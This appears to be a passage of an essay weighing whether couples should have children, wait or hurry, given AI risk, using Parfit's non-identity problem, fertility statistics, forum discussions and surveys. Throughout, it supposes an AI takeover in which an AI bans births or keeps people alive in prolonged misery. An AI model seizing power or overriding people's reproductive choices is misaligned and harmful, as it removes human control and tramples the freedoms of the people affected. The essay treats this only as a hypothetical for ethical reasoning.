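Anyone who claims that parents wronged such a child has to explain how things could have gone better for her. Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why this is difficult. He imagines a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. If she waited several years, she could give her child a better start in life, so her decision seems bad for the child. But a later pregnancy would involve a different egg and sperm and produce a different person, so the baby she has at 14 could never have had the better start. If that child's life is worth living, it is hard to say whom the girl has harmed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

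Suppose a couple have a daughter in 2027 and an AI stops births in 2035. At 25, she longs for a baby and asks her parents why they had her when they knew this might happen. They can answer that if they had waited to find out what AI would do, they would have had a different child or none. If she is glad on the whole to be alive, they haven't made her worse off by having her.

The couple also have a better defence than the girl in Parfit's example. Parfit thought the girl still had a reason to wait, because when the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who exist have worse lives than the people who could have existed instead. But the couple couldn't have had a luckier child by waiting. If births had stopped before they tried, they would have had no child, and if births had continued, the daughter born in 2027 could have become a parent too. Only a temporary ban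 complicates this, since a child born after it ended might never have to live under one.

Some philosophers try to solve the non-identity problem by saying that parents can wrong a child without making her worse off, if they create her knowing that one of her rights will go unfulfilled. The freedom to have children could be such a right. But the AI would be the one violating it, and her parents would have known only that this might happen. Parents who had children in the Soviet Union could be almost certain that the state would violate their children's rights, and few people think those parents did wrong.

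Being born infertile is a closer comparison. About one boy in 600 has Klinefelter syndrome, an extra X chromosome that usually leaves him infertile. Many of these men find out only when they try to have children. Some grieve over it, but hardly anyone thinks their parents wronged them by having them.

The parents' defence works only if the daughter's life is worth living, and a long life makes that condition more important. An AI that kills everybody limits how badly a child's life can go, whereas one that keeps people alive for thousands of years could keep them miserable for just as long. A 5 per cent chance of 2,000 bad years amounts to 100 expected years of misery, more than an ordinary lifetime. If there were a much larger chance of 2,000 good years, the gamble could still look excellent on average, but the parents would be taking it on someone else's behalf. One commenter on LessWrong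 wouldn't accept any chance of a thousand years of torture in return for a 99.99 per cent chance of utopia. Someone with that attitude has a stronger reason to avoid having children if AI might rule people than if it would kill them.

### Whether to wait or hurry

Most people who reply in these discussions don't think AI is a reason to give up on having children, although a few have put it off or decided against it. A possible birth ban is a reason to have children sooner. The table compares four ways the next few years might go for a couple who wait.

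| What happens while they wait | What they lose | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | A few years with a child | Easier final years, with no child to fear for |
| An AI bans births | Any chance of having a child | No child who has to live under the ban |
| AI goes well and medicine improves | A few years with a child | A safer pregnancy |
| Little changes | Some of their fertility | Time to save money and settle down |

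If everyone is going to die soon, whether to have children depends on how soon. One reply in *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* says that the first one to three years of parenthood are so draining that people can bear them only because they end. Someone who thinks disaster is probably two years away might reasonably decide not to spend those years pregnant or looking after an infant. Another reply suggests working out when the rewards of parenthood begin to outweigh the difficulties. That point may come earlier than people expect. A mother in a different thread had assumed that a child wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after her first baby was born, she felt it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day.

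If AI goes well, there is less reason to hurry to have children. An antinatalist commenter with high hopes for technology has advised people since 2012 to wait until they know more about what life can offer. Another commenter looks forward to becoming a parent once superintelligence has made the world safe. But a child born now would also benefit from better medicine when it arrived, so waiting would do fairly little for the child. The stronger reason to wait is that the couple wouldn't lose much by it, because the same medicine could probably restore their fertility.

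### A five-year delay, with numbers

Suppose a couple could have a child now but are thinking of waiting five years. Let b be the chance that an AI bans births in that time, and m the chance that AI instead leads to medicine that can restore their fertility. If neither happens, f is the chance that they will have become too old to conceive. The chance that they lose their child by waiting is:

L = b + f(1 − b − m)

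With a 3 per cent chance of a ban and a 10 per cent chance of losing fertility, and assuming for now no chance of better medicine, L is 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.97, or 12.7 per cent. Without the ban it would be 10 per cent, so ageing is still by far the larger risk.

The 10 per cent figure is realistic for a woman in her early thirties. The demographer Henri Leridon (2004) estimated that 91 per cent of women who start trying to conceive naturally at 30 will have a baby from a pregnancy that begins within four years, compared with 84 per cent of those who start at 35 and 64 per cent of those who start at 40. So about 8 per cent of the couples who would have succeeded at 30 would fail if they waited until 35, and about 24 per cent of those who would have succeeded at 35 would fail if they waited until 40. Leridon also calculated that fertility treatment would make up for half the births lost through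 the first delay and less than 30 per cent of those lost through the second.

The 3 per cent figure is much less solid. One way to reach it is to assume a 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover within five years, a 70 per cent chance that the AI cares enough to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that it then bans births. The product is 2.8 per cent. Only the 70 per cent comes from a published estimate, Greenblatt's. Replacing it with the 15 per cent that his sceptical reader allowed lowers the result to 0.6 per cent.

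Whether the couple should wait also depends on what they would gain. Suppose having a child now is worth 1 to them, and having one in five years is worth 1 + g, because they would have more money or a steadier relationship. Waiting is better if:

(1 − L)(1 + g) > 1

The table shows how large g has to be, still assuming no help from better medicine.

| Chance of losing fertility | No risk of a ban | 3% chance of a ban | 20% chance of a ban |
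|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (waiting from 30 to 35) | 9% | 12% | 36% |
| 10% | 11% | 15% | 39% |
| 24% (waiting from 35 to 40) | 32% | 36% | 64% |

If waiting carries a 10 per cent risk of losing fertility, an added 3 per cent risk of a ban changes the decision only if waiting would make having a child between 11 and 15 per cent better. Few couples could estimate the benefit of waiting that precisely. A 20 per cent risk of a ban would change the decision for many more people, but hardly anyone has argued that the risk is that high. The ban matters more to younger women, because a woman of 22 loses so little fertility by 27 that even a 3 per cent chance of a ban could be the larger risk.

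The possibility of better medicine has the opposite effect. A 20 per cent chance of it lowers L from 12.7 to 10.7 per cent, and a 27 per cent chance lowers L to 10 per cent, the same as without either possibility. So for someone fairly hopeful about AI, the chance of better medicine might offset the chance of a ban.

Couples often freeze eggs or embryos to reduce the risk. This helps with ageing but not with a ban, since an AI that stopped births could refuse to let people use what they had frozen. Waiting for a warning may not help either, because pregnancy takes nine months, many people would first need to find a partner, and an AI that planned to take over would have little reason to announce it.

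There is some evidence that people have children sooner when they fear a limit. The economist Scott Sumner points out in *Fertility and the AI event horizon* that China's birth rate rose after the one-child policy began in 1980 and didn't fall back to its 1980 level until 1993. He mentions the demographer Cai Yong's suggestion that the policy made people anxious and led them to have children younger, which could have made a second child more likely. This may partly explain the rise, but the large generation born in the 1960s was also reaching childbearing age.

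There is better evidence that a postponed child may never be born. Swissinfo's *Recul des naissances* ("Falling births") reports that births fell after the 2008 financial crisis and partly recovered in the following years. Each delay leaves less time, so a single setback, such as a separation, can leave someone childless or with one child instead of two. Earlier studies in Switzerland found that people ended up with, on average, over half a child fewer than they had wanted. Couples who wait to see what AI does take this risk in addition to the risk that AI will prevent them from having children.

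### Being born before the cut-off

Hurrying to have a child might also matter for the child's sake. Suppose the AI protects everyone who exists on the day births stop, perhaps because it cares only about existing people or has promised to keep them safe. Even a baby born the day before would receive everything the AI provides, but one due a day later might never be born.

About 133 million babies are born each year, or roughly 364,000 a day. If the last generation lived for 2,000 years on average, each extra day of births before the cut-off would add about 730 million years of life. On the total view, this is an enormous benefit, provided the lives are good. The same reasoning applies to the couple. If there is a 3 per cent chance that having a child now creates a 2,000-year life that would otherwise never exist, having the child adds 60 expected years of life. Even a 0.6 per cent chance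 adds 12.

On a strict person-affecting view, the child's future gives her parents no reason to conceive her before the deadline, but once she is born, her 2,000 years count in full and give them an overwhelming reason to keep her alive. People who hold the view may not mind this contrast, since they already think saving a life is completely different from starting one.

Parfit suggested a position in between, that causing someone to exist can benefit her even though never existing wouldn't have been worse for her. Someone who agrees can say that the parents benefited their daughter by having her in time, without saying that they would have wronged her by waiting. This seems close to how many people think about their own birth, since they are glad their parents met but don't think their parents had a duty to.

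The argument is weaker if the living have to share a fixed allotment. Some of each new child's years would then come from other people's lives, so a rush of births would gain less than the total suggests. A rush might also lead the AI to limit births sooner, if it planned to do so out of concern about population growth. If the AI protects babies only because they exist, it also has to decide whether to protect pregnancies already under way.

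The cut-off gives a couple who don't want a child little reason to have one. The total view implies that they should consider having one, but it implies the same about every happy child they could have in a world without AI, and very few people live by that.

### How people who expect superintelligence decide

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote in *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* that AI was the reason he didn't have a second child. He had raised his probability of advanced AI arriving by 2040 from 30 per cent to over 70 per cent, and had since come to expect it even sooner. He didn't think there was a clear answer for everyone. The thread also gives a more practical reason not to have children: a child could get in the way of work on making AI safe.

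In another LessWrong discussion about whether to have a baby in 2024, one commenter called having children "basically a freeroll", a gambler's term for a bet that can't lose. The commenter reasoned that having children is great if AI goes well, and that it doesn't matter whether you had them if AI kills everyone quickly. The commenter advised people to have a child if they would have wanted one without the recent progress in AI.

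Others objected that the child's death does matter, because parents who expected their child to die too would live with much more anguish, and the child might also mind dying. The freeroll argument also leaves out what the commenter called "intermediate outcomes", such as a birth ban. A ban strengthens the argument for people who want a family, because those who hadn't already had a child would never get another chance. A long dystopia weakens it, because the bet can lose if the AI keeps the child alive in misery.

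In 2025, a writer in his twenties or thirties posted on the same forum, mourning the ordinary life he no longer expected. He thought advanced AI would more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years, but he also saw some chance of a utopia in which people lived for billions of years. Either way, he didn't expect to raise a family in a world like today's. He considered raising one in a simulation but rejected the idea. He wouldn't want to raise simulated children who felt nothing, and he thought it would be wrong to make children who could feel live in a worse world than the real one.

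One critic told him that AI had made him unwilling to raise a family, not unable to. She thought he had a better than 90 per cent chance of bringing up children in a fairly normal way. She later put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1 per cent, and the chance that it would kill everyone within a century of its creation at 5 per cent. That implies at most a 0.05 per cent chance of extinction within 20 years, a thousand times lower than his estimate. Another reader compared her advice to telling a medieval Norwegian not to worry about the plague and then admitting that you don't believe in it. That is a little unfair, because she had also said that he was overconfident about superintelligence. But her disagreement with him was mainly about forecasts, and arguments about what makes a child's life worthwhile couldn't settle it.

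Someone else asked why he didn't plan to wait for utopia and have children then. It is a good question for anyone who expects AI either to kill everyone or to make life wonderful. But it assumes that people in utopia would still be free to have children.

Forecasters disagree widely about when this might happen. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected human-level AI, under a demanding definition, around 2050 if it comes this century. Kokotajlo's group expects much faster progress, and estimated in April 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months.

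### Fear among parents

This worry has recently spread well beyond LessWrong. Shammas (2026) interviewed Molly Kinder, a mother of three who had worked on AI policy, for the CNN article *Parents confront a new fear*. Kinder read warnings from AI insiders about human extinction while walking home after dropping her children at school, and she said she reacted "as a mother" and not as an expert.

Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI* ("Mothers against AI"), a Bulgarian version of the CNN report, describes several other parents. One mother of a three-and-a-half-year-old boy had thought hard about climate change before having him, but hadn't considered superintelligence. Now it is always at the back of her mind. Another mother brought a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter to meetings with congressional staff and was in tears by the end of each one.

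These mothers had their children before they began to worry about AI, so we learn more from their stories about living with the fear than about deciding whether to have a baby. But the computer scientist David Krueger, who has warned about AI for years, told CNN that he has no children partly because he worries about what will happen if people lose control of AI systems.

A poll mentioned in the same report found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival. But the question was about danger, and people can believe in a danger without changing their plans. Many people had babies during the Cold War while expecting a nuclear war.

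### What surveys show

Surveys suggest that most people who avoid parenthood have other reasons. According to Axios' *Why more U.S. adults are choosing not to have kids* (2024), 47 per cent of childless American adults under 50 said they were unlikely to have children, up 10 percentage points from 2018. Pew Research Center, which ran the survey, found that 57 per cent of those adults cited not wanting children as a major reason, 44 per cent cited wanting to focus on other things, and 38 per cent cited concerns about the state of the world.

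Pew gave people ten possible reasons for not having children and asked whether each was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason (Cohen, 2026, *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*). AI wasn't on the list, so someone who feared it would probably have chosen the state of the world, along with people worried about war or politics. The sample was small, with 770 people under 50 and a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points, according to NewsNation's *Why no children?*. Pew ran the survey in spring 2024, well before the alarm of September 2026.

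More recent surveys point to money and relationships. UNFPA, the United Nations population agency, asked more than 108,000 adults aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries what stood in the way of the relationships and families they wanted. In every region, respondents mainly cited money and housing. All respondents had internet access, so in poorer countries they may have been better off than most people their age.

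*Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities* (Kearney, Wilson and Barson, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 8,000 American adults and an experiment that randomly varied the details of imaginary lives and asked how satisfying each life would be. Childless people aged 25 to 34 who had never married thought a good relationship, a good career, ample money and owning a home would each add much more to their satisfaction than children would. Without a good relationship, they expected children to make life worse. Respondents who had married and had children thought children made life better. Having children may have changed their minds, or people who valued family life may have been more likely to start a family.

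These results suggest that AI could affect births long before any takeover, by making careers and incomes less secure. Swissinfo reports that young graduates have fewer entry-level jobs available to them and suggests that this uncertainty may give people another reason to delay having children. Mind Matters (2025) describes a more extreme prediction by the computer scientist Subhash Kak, who expects AI to take so many jobs that birth rates collapse, because people will hesitate to have children when prospects are so poor. However, people without jobs would also have more time for children.

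AI can't be the main cause of the decline in births so far. The Straits Times' *Why so few babies?* notes that American births have fallen by about 23 per cent since 2007, and that births in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Finland kept falling through the 2010s even as their economies recovered. Most of this happened before anyone outside a small community worried about superintelligence. The article attributes the decline to a general uncertainty about the future. It describes a couple who had planned for five years to start a family, then put it off after wildfires, political changes and worries about racial profiling and unvaccinated classmates. If such uncertainty does discourage people from having children, fear of AI could add to it, even among those who never name AI as their reason.

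A survey could ask people who want children whether AI has changed their plans, and in which direction. It would need to separate people who fear extinction from those who fear losing their jobs, because the first group might give up on having children while the second might only postpone it. Anyone who expected a birth ban would instead have reason to have children earlier.

Sumner doubts that anyone can predict birth rates once AI dominates the economy. He imagines a future in which, even without superintelligence, robots do nearly all the work and everyone lives like a billionaire. People might then have even fewer children because they had so many entertaining things to do. Or technology might make raising children so much easier that large families became the centre of life for people who no longer had jobs. He thinks either is possible. A ban on having children would do far more harm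 in the second case, because children would be so much of what people lived for.
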